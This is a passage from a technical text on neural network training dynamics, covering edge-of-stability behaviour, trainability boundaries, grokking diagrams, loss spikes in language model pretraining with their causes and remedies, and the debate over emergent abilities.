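A diagram drawn against c, the learning rate η times the initial sharpness, is most informative about the start of training, because the sharpness changes later. As *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* recounts, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that under gradient descent on the whole training set, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. It then hovers around that value while the loss keeps falling, though not at every step. They called this the edge of stability.

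In 2022 Damian and colleagues explained why training stays there, using two coupled quantities, the displacement q along the steepest direction and the sharpness λ. Each step multiplies q by 1 − ηλ. Training raises λ at a steady rate, while the oscillation in q lowers it in proportion to q². When λ exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows until it pulls λ back below 2/η. The oscillation then dies away, and λ rises again.

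In the learning-rate diagram, the limit 2/sharpness is calculated from the curvature at one point, so it separates runs that converge from runs that diverge only if the curvature stays fixed. In a network, the sharpness adjusts to the learning rate. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* tested this by training a one-block transformer at 56 learning rates η between 0.02 and 4, with three seeds. For each seed, training succeeded at 48 of the learning rates. In these successful runs, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07. A plot of final sharpness against learning rate would therefore follow the smooth curve 2/η across the whole trainable range, with no kink between a lazy and a catapult phase. Kalra and Barkeshli place the catapult in a short early stage, before the sharpness starts its slow rise. They also note that with a cross-entropy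 loss, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the sharpness reaches a maximum and then drops while remaining below 2/η.

Between two and six directions had curvatures above 2/η at once, but the average curvature along the steps that training took matched 2/η to within 0.2%. This plausibly explains why the sharpness slightly exceeded the limit. A small excess therefore isn't a sign that a run is about to diverge.

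The boundary of divergence was also irregular in this experiment. In one seed, every learning rate from 2.04 upward diverged. In another, a learning rate of 1.68 diverged while 2.47 still trained. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped such boundaries using a separate learning rate for each of two layers and usually 500 steps of training, then zoomed in through about 50 images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, doubling the magnification each time. In every condition tested, the boundary between settings that trained and settings that diverged was fractal, with fine structure at successive magnifications. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* proves that the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges can also have a fractal boundary. It is almost impossible to tell which side of that boundary a nearby point is on.

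In a smooth network, the final weights after any fixed number of steps are analytic in the learning rates, so a true fractal boundary, like the stability limit itself, exists only in the limit of infinite training time. In practice, a coarse grid can show a clean line where a finer one would show scattered islands of success and failure, and a single run near the line is a poor predictor of how neighbouring runs will turn out.

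### Signals in an untrained network

Another well-known diagram describes untrained networks. Its axes are the spread of a network's random initial weights and the spread of its biases. In the ordered region, two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, and in the chaotic region they move apart. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Poole and colleagues found the transition between the two regions in 2016.

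Whether a wide, fully connected network is ordered or chaotic depends on a single number χ, the variance of the weights (scaled by width) multiplied by the average squared slope of the activation function. At each layer, a small difference between two inputs changes by a factor that χ determines. The difference shrinks when χ is below 1, which makes the network ordered, and grows when χ is above 1, which makes it chaotic. With tanh units, no biases and a scaled weight variance below 1, the signal fades to zero with depth. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so χ equals the scaled weight variance and the boundary is at a variance of 1.

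Depth has the same role here as training time has on the parabola. If each layer multiplies a difference by 0.99, 90% of it remains after 10 layers, 37% after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000. The boundary is exact only in the limit of infinite width and infinite depth. Infinite width makes χ the same for every random draw of the weights, and infinite depth makes differences shrink to nothing even when χ is slightly below 1. In a network of 10 layers, the change across χ = 1 is gradual.

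The line is still useful because it predicts whether very deep networks of this kind can train. Schoenholz and colleagues showed in 2016 that the depth to which a signal survives grows without limit near the transition, so these networks can train only if they start close to it. Kalra and Barkeshli started their networks at this boundary for the same reason, and note that other initializations may give a different learning-rate diagram.

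### Four outcomes of a grokking run

Diagrams of grokking often divide the settings of two hyperparameters, such as weight decay and learning rate, into four regions. A run that fits neither its training data nor unseen data is labelled confusion, and one that fits only its training data is labelled memorization. A run that fits both is labelled comprehension if it fits unseen data soon after its training data, and grokking if the delay is long.

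To apply these labels, the experimenter has to choose an accuracy that counts as a fit, a maximum number of training steps, and a delay that counts as long. Changing the step limit alone can move a boundary a long way. In Yang's measurements of clock addition, the network generalized later when weight decay was weaker. The table shows how far the boundary moves by relabeling those runs using the average step at which test accuracy passed 50%.

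| Maximum number of steps | Weight decays labelled grokking | Weight decays labelled memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 and below |
| 20,000 | 0.7 and above | 0.5 and below |
| 50,000 | 0.3 and above | 0.2 and below |
| 100,000 | 0.2 and above | 0.1 and below |
| 200,000 | 0.1 and above | none of the values from 0.1 to 1.0 |

Yang's fitted formula implies that training ten times longer moves the boundary between memorization and grokking to a weight decay about 6.5 times smaller. Over this range, that boundary is a contour of the waiting time. The boundary between grokking and comprehension is a contour by definition, since it marks where the delay between memorization and generalization equals a chosen number of steps. When Yang trained on half of the possible sums, the network generalized at about step 1,250. If it still memorized the training data in about 250 steps, the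 delay was about 1,000 steps, which counts as comprehension if the cut-off is 2,000 steps and as grokking if it is 500.

The edge of the confusion region can be less arbitrary. A network may fail to fit its training data because the learning rate is so large that training diverges, or because weight decay is so strong that zero weights have the lowest loss, as in the two-layer chain. In both cases the change is non-analytic in some limit, so one diagram can contain both a real boundary and an arbitrary contour.

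A diagram is more informative if it shows the measured quantities, such as final test accuracy and the step at which it rose, before they are turned into labels, and if the grid is repeated with a longer step limit. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* includes a phase map of this general kind, but Bi and colleagues treat it only as context for their finite-size tests.

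## Loss spikes in language model pretraining

A hyperparameter diagram gives each run a single label, so it doesn't show whether the loss rose suddenly during a successful run. These spikes are common in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Some last only a few steps, while in others the loss stays high until someone stops the run.

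### What engineers have recorded

Google's engineers encountered loss spikes while training PaLM, one of the first very large language models. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes one common response, which was to return to an earlier checkpoint, skip the batches of data near the spike and continue training. The PaLM team also replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur, so bad data alone could not explain them.

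Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, describe loss spikes in Ant Group's Ling models, the larger of which has 290 billion weights. Narrow spikes did little harm, while wide ones hurt stability and the final model. They attribute most spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, and some to faulty hardware. When a wide spike appeared, their system skipped the update, saved the data and retried the step. If the spike came back, the system lowered the learning rate for that step. They say this worked better than doing nothing, but give no comparison to show how much better.

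*K2-Horizon*, which covers six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, gives the most detailed count of loss spikes. It defines a spike as starting when the loss rises more than 5 typical fluctuations above its recent median, and ending once the loss has stayed less than 2 fluctuations above the median for three steps. In one single-step spike, the largest model's loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, or about 15 fluctuations, so one fluctuation was about 0.012 and a rise of about 0.06 was enough to count as a spike. In the first phase of this model's training, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer, and the largest reached about 950 fluctuations.

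| Model | Peak learning rate | Spikes per 100,000 steps | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.0008, then decaying | 11 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 20 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 37 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 9 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B mixture of experts | 0.0004 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 0.00014 | 40 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 0.00014 | 30 | 62% | 11 |

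The rates cover only the steps that led to the final models. A rollback rewinds a run to a point before its latest checkpoint. The 36B model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 4.7 billion of its weights for any one token.

*K2-Horizon* suggests that holding the learning rate at its peak keeps spikes going. Most of the runs that did this had not far from 40% of their spikes in the first 40% of the run, as they would if spikes came at a steady rate. In the 0.9B model, whose learning rate decayed, nearly all the spikes came early. The team's previous model, K2-V2, whose learning rate also decayed, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training, compared with 52% for the 32B model, its closest counterpart. These models differ in more than their learning-rate schedules, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The largest model's next stage of training, mostly at a lower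 learning rate, gives some further support. It had 12 spikes in 57,000 steps, only about a third fewer per step than before, but ten of them barely passed the threshold.

The 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batch at every step, with the same peak learning rate, but one had 225 spikes and the other 30. The difference must therefore come from the networks rather than the data order.

Replays in this run gave a more complicated picture than PaLM's. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within four steps. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. The problem recurred later, and the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the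 problem.

PaLM's result and this one are compatible if a spike needs both a vulnerable network and a batch that triggers it. The network is already vulnerable at a checkpoint 40 steps before the spike. Small rounding differences between runs have time to grow when the replay starts a few thousand steps earlier, which may be why the longer replay reached a less vulnerable state.

A growing gradient comes too late to be a useful warning of a spike. In the first phase, a gradient norm one standard deviation above normal over the preceding ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Elevated gradients 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable additional effect. Spikes occurred at about one step in 2,500, so even a gradient two standard deviations high would raise the chance only to about one in 700. *K2-Horizon* points out that the rise in the last ten steps may also be the beginning of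 the spike itself.

### Adam's step size

Most language models train with Adam or with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It divides the learning rate η by √v, so weights with small gradients get a larger effective learning rate. At each step,

v becomes β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

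where g is the current gradient and β₂, usually between 0.9 and 0.999, sets how slowly v forgets old gradients. A similar constant, β₁, does the same for the average gradient.

On a parabola with curvature λ, plain gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of 2/λ. For Adam, the limit applies to η/√v. Adam also averages the gradient, which raises the limit by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 19 for the usual β₁ of 0.9. On a parabola with curvature 1, instability should therefore begin when η/√v reaches 38. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a single weight on this parabola at several learning rates, all far below 2. In every run the loss fell steadily and then spiked when η/√v reached about 38.

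As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradient shrinks, v shrinks after it, and the effective learning rate grows until it crosses the stability limit. The gradient then grows, which should raise v and restore stability, but v responds slowly. To double v in one step, a gradient has to be about 32 times √v when β₂ is 0.999, and about 4.6 times √v when β₂ is 0.95.

In one run with β₂ at 0.99, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782, but v kept shrinking until step 845. Over those 63 steps, the effective learning rate grew by about another 37% while the network was already unstable. With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, v kept up with the gradient, and the loss oscillated near the limit without a spike.

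Bai and colleagues looked for the same sequence in larger networks. In a transformer with about 10 million weights, v decayed by a factor of about 0.999 per step before each of seven spikes. This is the rate β₂ sets when new gradients add almost nothing to v. Retraining with β₂ at 0.9 reduced the spikes. In a 187-million-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, lower values of β₂ also gave fewer spikes.

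They also tried to predict when a spike would start. The largest effective curvature often exceeded 2/η without a spike, because the weights may hardly be moving in that direction. The curvature along the gradient predicted spikes better. In the transformer, all seven spikes matched periods when it stayed above 2/η for three steps in a row. Testing a given step requires information from the next one, so the test identifies a spike as it begins and leaves little time to act.

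The single-weight parabola shows that a spike can occur without any change in the loss surface, but not that large models spike for this reason alone. Bai and colleagues expect the surface and the optimizer to interact in practice. All the models in *K2-Horizon* used a β₂ of 0.95 and still spiked, so a fairly low β₂ doesn't eliminate spikes. The two papers may disagree less about warning signs than they seem to. In the 187-million-weight model, gradients in some layers became unusually small before a spike. These drops could easily go unnoticed in the total gradient norm, which *K2-Horizon* analysed, because larger layers dominate that norm.

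### Seeds and uneven data

Ordinary fluctuations in training loss come from the batches, since some text is harder to predict. Two networks that start from different random weights but see the same batches therefore have nearly the same fluctuations. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, found that two transformers that differed only in their starting weights spiked at different steps, even though their ordinary fluctuations stayed aligned.

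They reproduced spikes in linear regression, which has a simple loss surface. The model had 1,024 weights and learned from batches of eight random examples. The inputs varied along 20,000 directions, with the size of the variation along direction i proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0.3, raising the learning rate eventually made training diverge, but without spikes beforehand. At α = 0.9, training spiked at learning rates just below those that made it diverge, with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent.

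The value of α determines whether a few directions dominate. At α = 0.3 the leading direction holds about 0.8% of the inputs' total variance, and at α = 0.9 it holds about 53%. If a typical batch multiplies the error in the leading direction by 0.8, while one batch in ten multiplies it by −1.9, the squared error falls by about 6% per step on average. However, two bad batches in a row multiply it by 13. These jumps would average out if hundreds of directions contributed equally, but when one direction dominates, they appear as spikes in the total loss.

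Tian and Paquette prove that when α is below 0.5, the loss of such a model approaches a smooth, predictable curve as the model grows. The proof fails when α is above 0.5, and random spikes can then persist at any model size. Applying this analysis to a transformer requires strong assumptions, including that the distribution of inputs to each layer stays the same over the simulated period. Under these assumptions, their simulation predicted spiky behaviour from a checkpoint of a transformer trained with β₂ close to 1.

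### A drift that should be harmless

A different cause is at work in the last layer of the network. This layer multiplies the hidden vector h at each position by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), so the probabilities and the loss don't change.

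The gradients don't change either. The gradient for row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)·h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The p's and the y's each add up to 1, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the average row where it started. The gradient passed back to the rest of the network is the sum of the rows, each weighted by pᵢ − yᵢ, so anything all rows share cancels there too. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, a model whose average row has become very large makes the same predictions and learns in the same way as one whose average row is zero.

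Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed in 2025 that Adam makes the average row drift. This happens because Adam rescales each weight separately. Suppose the gradients in one column of the matrix, for three tokens, are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to zero. If √v is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for these tokens, Adam's rescaled gradients are −1, 2 and 3, which add up to 4. The values of v differ a lot between rows because some tokens are far more common than others.

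Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the polygon experiments, attribute the damage to rounding error. Large models usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with the size of the numbers.

| Size of the logits | Gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values | Effect of one gap on the odds between two tokens |
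|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.008 | 1% |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 13% |
| 64 to 128 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 256 to 512 | 2 | 7 times |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 8 | about 3,000 times |

Logits of 0 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits drift down by 1,025, bfloat16 rounds both to −1,024, and the probabilities become 50% each. Subtracting the largest logit before the softmax doesn't help, because rounding has already erased the difference. The rounding error depends on the size of the average logit relative to the spread between logits, and the measured error grew with this ratio.

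### Masking tokens and skipping batches

Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights at unusually high learning rates, which produce in small models the instabilities seen in large ones. They added a normalization step inside attention to remove another known source of spikes, and used AdamW with β₂ = 0.95. They distinguish fast spikes, after which the loss recovers, from delayed spikes, after which it doesn't.

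A few tokens account for most of the height of a fast spike. At the peak of one spike, a 162-million-weight model was given a passage ending in "Command", and the correct next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model assigned a logit of 782 to the unrelated token "ible", and its loss on "ery" was 610, compared with the usual 3 or 4 per token. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept "ery" as the target, the loss fell to 12.7.

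Excluding the highest-loss tokens, as few as 0.2% of the total, from the training signal removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well overall. The team also tried skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average, and restoring the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but new spikes soon followed. This fits the *K2-Horizon* replays, where getting past one bad stretch led to another.

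Adding learned gains to the model's normalization layers worked much better. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides each hidden vector by the root mean square of its entries, and some then multiply each entry by a learned gain. In five pairs of runs, each matched on seed and settings, every run without the gains had fast spikes and large swings in its average logit, while every run with them trained smoothly. The paper doesn't explain why the gains help.

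### Delayed spikes and number formats

The delayed kind appeared even with learned gains. Chen and colleagues call it a time-bomb spike because the run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. To find it, they trained 404-million-weight models on 96 billion tokens, or about 240 tokens per weight, which is about twelve times the amount usually considered most compute-efficient for a model of that size. They used no weight decay, because early experiments suggested that weight decay delays the failure, and they used smaller batches, which make it happen sooner.

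In one experiment with seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, the loss curves were nearly the same for most of training, but at some of the higher learning rates the loss on held-out text stopped falling and then rose steadily. The logits had been growing all along, and grew faster toward the end. In a separate set of models with 28 million weights, runs of 4 billion tokens ended before any serious trouble, while runs of 16 billion tokens failed, so testing a recipe only on short runs would miss the problem.

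To test whether rounding causes the failures, the team varied the precision of only the last layer in 28-million-weight models. One version stored and multiplied the layer's weights in 32-bit numbers. A second used the usual mixed setting, which stores weights in 32-bit numbers but multiplies in bfloat16. A third also stored the layer's weights and optimizer averages in bfloat16. A run counted as failed if three consecutive evaluations after its midpoint were at least 0.01 worse than its best.

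| Peak learning rate | 32-bit | Mixed | All bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | not run | not run | 0 of 5 failed |
| 0.003 | not run | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | not run | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | not run | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At regular intervals, the researchers also recomputed the logits in 32-bit arithmetic from the same hidden vectors. The difference between these and the bfloat16 logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but the loss stayed normal.

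This is strong evidence that precision matters, because the team changed precision directly and the failures changed with it. It is less clear whether 32-bit arithmetic fixes the problem or only delays it. The gaps between adjacent 32-bit numbers are 65,536 times smaller than in bfloat16, so the logits could drift much further before rounding did the same damage, and that could take far longer than any of these runs lasted.

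The experiments also differ greatly from ordinary practice. A learning rate of 0.1 is more than a hundred times the highest in the *K2-Horizon* table, although learning rates are hard to compare across setups. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to spikes in larger models at normal settings.

### Remedies and what they act on

Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose overall norm exceeds a limit. It protects against one huge gradient, but under Adam a modest gradient can still produce a large step when v, the running average of squared gradients, is very small. In *K2-Horizon*, clipping took effect on only 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. Skipping, retrying and rolling back change which batch is used with which network state, so they can get a run past an unstable period but don't fix the underlying weakness.

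Other remedies act on Adam's averages. A lower β₂ makes v respond faster. Raising ε, the small constant that Adam adds to √v before dividing, limits how large the effective learning rate can become. In a small network, Bai and colleagues raised ε to 0.1 just as a spike was starting, and the spike did not develop. Using a large ε from the beginning can slow learning. They also prove that on the single-weight parabola, lowering the learning rate over time can't prevent the instability if β₂ is close enough to 1, because the learning rate falls only as a power of the number of steps, while √v falls exponentially.

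Several methods keep the logits small. PaLM's engineers introduced z-loss, which adds 10⁻⁴·(ln Z)² to the loss, where Z is the softmax denominator. If Z starts near 1, shifting every logit up by 10 adds 0.01 to the loss and shifting them by 100 adds 1, so the penalty is small until the drift is large. Centering subtracts the average row of the last layer from every row after each training step. Chen's team proposes training the last layer by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a running average of past gradients, and keeping AdamW for everything else. Without Adam's separate rescaling of each weight's update, the row updates still add up to zero, so the average row doesn't change.

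The three methods reach similar losses at moderate learning rates but not at high ones. The table gives the final loss on held-out text for 404-million-weight models without learned gains, the setting that produces fast spikes. An asterisk marks runs that spiked and never recovered.

| Method for the last layer | Learning rate 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.295 | 11.1* | 28.2* |
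| Centering | 3.172 | 3.231 | 7.1* |
| z-loss | 3.161 | 3.249 | 6.6* |
| Momentum descent | 3.186 | 3.173 | 3.167 |

Momentum descent needs a momentum of 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9, because without Adam's rescaling the rows for rare tokens learn very slowly. When the last layer was stored entirely in bfloat16, momentum descent prevented the delayed failures but ended at a noticeably higher loss than the other two methods.

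In 404-million-weight models trained at a learning rate of 0.15, z-loss greatly improved the average final loss but may not have changed how often the loss spiked. Over five seeds, 0.106% of steps counted as spikes with z-loss and 0.085% with plain AdamW, and the uncertainties overlap.

All three methods prevented delayed failures in the 28-million-weight models and kept the rounding error small. Chen and colleagues conclude that controlling rounding error is what the methods have in common. That is plausible, but the measurement can't establish it, because anything that keeps the logits small also keeps their rounding errors small. The evidence that rounding causes the failures comes from the runs that changed only the precision.

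Normalization can also act on the numbers inside the network. In a hidden vector of 6,144 entries, a normalized entry can be as large as 78 if it holds nearly all of the vector's size. *K2-Horizon* limits this in four of its models by normalizing the entries in groups, and reports that the change made training substantially more stable. The spike counts, however, don't show a clear pattern. The 375B model had no grouping and was unstable, but so was the 7B model, which had four groups, while the 0.9B model was stable without grouping. The Ling team used HeadNorm for the last layer and added z-loss to the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts.

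### An excursion or a new phase

When a run recovers from a spike, the loss returns to its earlier trend. In terms of phases, this is an excursion, because the network briefly leaves its old state and then returns. The single-step spike in the *K2-Horizon* run, where the loss reached 1.07 and training continued as before, looks like a clear example. Wide spikes are harder to classify, because engineers usually roll back the run before anyone can see whether the network would return to its old state. After the spike at step 84,114, the loss was still raised when the branch ended 433 steps later.

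The training loss can also return to its old value while something else has changed. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer to find marked items in sequences, with 1,800 training examples and 200 test examples, and sorted its spikes into four kinds:

- After a neutral spike, both training and test loss went on falling as before.
- After a benign spike, a test loss that had been stuck at a high value dropped quickly.
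- After a malignant spike, the training loss recovered but the test loss stopped improving.
- After a catastrophic spike, neither recovered.

In the benign and malignant spikes, the network seems to have moved from one region of weight space to another. The curvature along the gradient rose above 2/η in all four kinds of spike, so the outcome can't be predicted from this trigger. Such a move within one run is at most a dynamical transition, since nobody varied a setting. It resembles the catapult effect, in which the loss also rises briefly on the way to a flatter region.

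The boundary between settings where runs stay stable and settings where they fail is the better candidate for a phase transition. The precision experiment maps a small part of such a boundary. With the last layer stored entirely in bfloat16, the boundary falls between learning rates of about 0.001 and 0.01, and in the mixed setting it is near 0.03. Close to the boundary, some seeds fail and others survive, so at this run length it covers a range of learning rates.

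The boundary would count as a transition only if the band narrowed to a point in some limit. Infinite training time sharpens the stability limit on a parabola, but it may have a different effect here. If the average row drifts steadily and nothing pulls it back, longer runs will fail at lower and lower learning rates, until no learning rate is safe. Weight decay could prevent this. AdamW moves the average row by some amount u per unit of learning rate and shrinks it in proportion to its size, so the two effects balance when the row reaches u divided by the weight decay. If the logits are still small enough for bfloat16 at that point, the run could stay stable indefinitely, and there would be a real boundary in weight decay. This argument is rough because u can change during training. Repeating the precision experiment with several weight decays and run lengths would test it.

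The regression model of Tian and Paquette has a clearer boundary, the learning rate at which training diverges. With batches much smaller than the square root of the number of weights, gradient noise contributes to the instability, so the boundary depends on all the curvatures, not just the largest. When α is large, spikes appear as the learning rate approaches the boundary, much as fluctuations grow near a continuous transition. But in a magnet away from Tc, the random variation of the magnetization shrinks as spins are added, whereas spikes can remain in this model however large it is. When α is small, the model diverges without spiking first, so a smooth loss curve does not guarantee that the learning rate is far from the boundary.

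Nobody has yet run a finite-size test of these boundaries in language models. In the fast-spike experiments, AdamW first failed to recover at a learning rate of 0.21 with 162 million weights and at 0.175 with 404 million. Many mechanisms would make the boundary move with size, and two sizes aren't enough to tell whether it also gets sharper.

### The slingshot effect

Loss can also spike in small networks that learn clock arithmetic. It jumps abruptly and then recovers, in runs where the network may later generalize. Thilak and colleagues described this pattern in a 2022 study of grokking under adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and called it the slingshot mechanism. The spikes now have two explanations, neither of which requires a phase transition.

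The first is Adam's delayed response. A network that has memorized its training sums has tiny gradients, so v keeps shrinking during the memorization phase and the effective learning rate rises toward the limit. This would produce spikes even in exact arithmetic, as it does on the parabola.

The second is rounding in the gradient. When a network gives the correct answer a probability p very close to 1, a computer may store it as exactly 1. The gradient for the correct answer, p − 1, then becomes zero, while the wrong answers keep their tiny positive gradients. The gradients no longer add up to zero, and Adam can enlarge the remainder. In 32-bit arithmetic with a 97-hour clock, this begins when the correct answer leads all the others by about 22 in logit. Chen and colleagues report that two 2026 papers, by Liu and colleagues and by Barron and colleagues, attribute the slingshot spikes to numerical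 errors of this kind.

The delayed failures of language models seem related but not identical. Liu and colleagues found abnormal logit growth while training a GPT model, but no slingshot spikes. Chen and colleagues tested a corrected softmax calculation from Barron's team, which keeps the gradients balanced, on their models with 28 million weights. With the last layer entirely in bfloat16, all five seeds still failed, though later. In the mixed setting, none failed within 16 billion tokens, although the logits and their rounding error kept growing. This last result suggests that errors in the gradient calculation contribute to the failures, not only rounding in the logits.

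An experiment on clock arithmetic could distinguish between the two explanations for slingshots by testing every combination of standard or corrected softmax with high or low β₂. If rounding causes the spikes, the corrected softmax should remove them at both values of β₂. If Adam's delay is enough to cause them, they should persist with the corrected softmax when β₂ is high.

Researchers also disagree about whether the spikes help a network generalize. Test loss drops after benign spikes, which is evidence that they can, but malignant spikes have the same trigger and the opposite result. Yang's measurements of clock addition give a simpler explanation for when grokking happens, because the delay closely tracked weight decay over a tenfold range. A direct test would start two copies of a network from a checkpoint just before a slingshot spike and raise ε in one to suppress the spike. If both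 copies then generalize at about the same step, the spike was only a side effect of long training with small gradients.

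## Abilities that appear only in larger models

The best-known claims about sudden abilities in language models come from comparing separate models of different sizes, whereas a loss spike occurs within a single training run.

### What each point stands for

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. As scale increases, performance stays near chance up to a critical size and then rises well above chance, a change they described as a phase transition. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) put the number of catalogued abilities at 137.

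Much of the evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which a model is given a few solved examples in its input and then has to solve a new problem without further training. The table lists some of the models that first performed clearly above chance. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

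| Ability | Model family | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

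Each point on these curves is a different model, usually trained once. The horizontal axis normally shows training compute. Within a family, compute rises with the number of weights, because designers often train every size on the same number of examples. Between families, the amount of text also changes. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's weights but used similar compute, so it must have been trained on roughly four times as much text. This is why the MMLU threshold varies fourfold in weights but less than twofold in compute. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergence is best viewed as a function of many correlated variables.

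Abilities also depend on factors other than model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this, but nobody had tested these factors one at a time.

The spacing between model sizes also affects how sudden a jump looks. For both Gopher and Chinchilla, the largest model in the MMLU comparison scored above chance, while the next largest, with 7 billion weights, did not. The rise could have happened anywhere in a fortyfold range of sizes for Gopher and a tenfold range for Chinchilla. Sparse checkpoints create the same problem within a training run, but filling a gap between model sizes requires training another large model.

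Extrapolation from smaller models failed in at least one well-documented case. When GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context at its largest size, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM later beat chance with a similar architecture and far more compute. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". That seems too generous, since their definition does not specify a limit in which the change would become sharp. It also depends on a judgment about what counts as near chance, and two of them sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand.

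### Ten tokens in a row

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. The same model outputs can show a jump under one metric and steady progress under another.

Suppose a benchmark gives credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then scores p¹⁰ on average.

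| Probability per token | Whole answer right | Average number of tokens right | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 8 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 9.8 | 0.02 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.98 adds 71. A small test makes the early gains look even smaller. At 0.50, a model has about a 9% chance of answering at least one of 100 questions correctly, so it will usually score zero.

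Longer answers sharpen the curve. If the probability p of getting each token right is 0.98, a 100-token answer scores only 13%. For high p, the score depends almost entirely on the answer length multiplied by 1 − p, so the curves for different lengths collapse onto one another when plotted against that product, as rescaled curves for magnets of different sizes do. A finite-size test that used answer length as the size would therefore find a boundary at p = 1 even if the network improved at a steady rate.

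Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored addition problems with new metrics, the sequence of digits in models' answers became steadily more accurate as the models got larger. According to Hong and Hong, the three researchers found mostly smooth curves across model families once they used continuous metrics, but acknowledged that some discontinuities could be real.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. They measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, and it improved with model size on all six, even among models that still scored at chance. But three tasks that require written answers still showed a jump under metrics that give partial credit. Several of the other emergent tasks are classification tasks, where a model picks from a short list, so the ten-token calculation doesn't apply.

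Results on multiple-choice tasks suggest one reason a smooth loss can mislead. As models grew, the average log-probability of both correct and incorrect answers rose. The two separated only at a certain size, where accuracy also rose. The loss on the correct answer can therefore improve as a model gets better at judging what answers look like in general, before it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

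### A threshold in the pretraining loss

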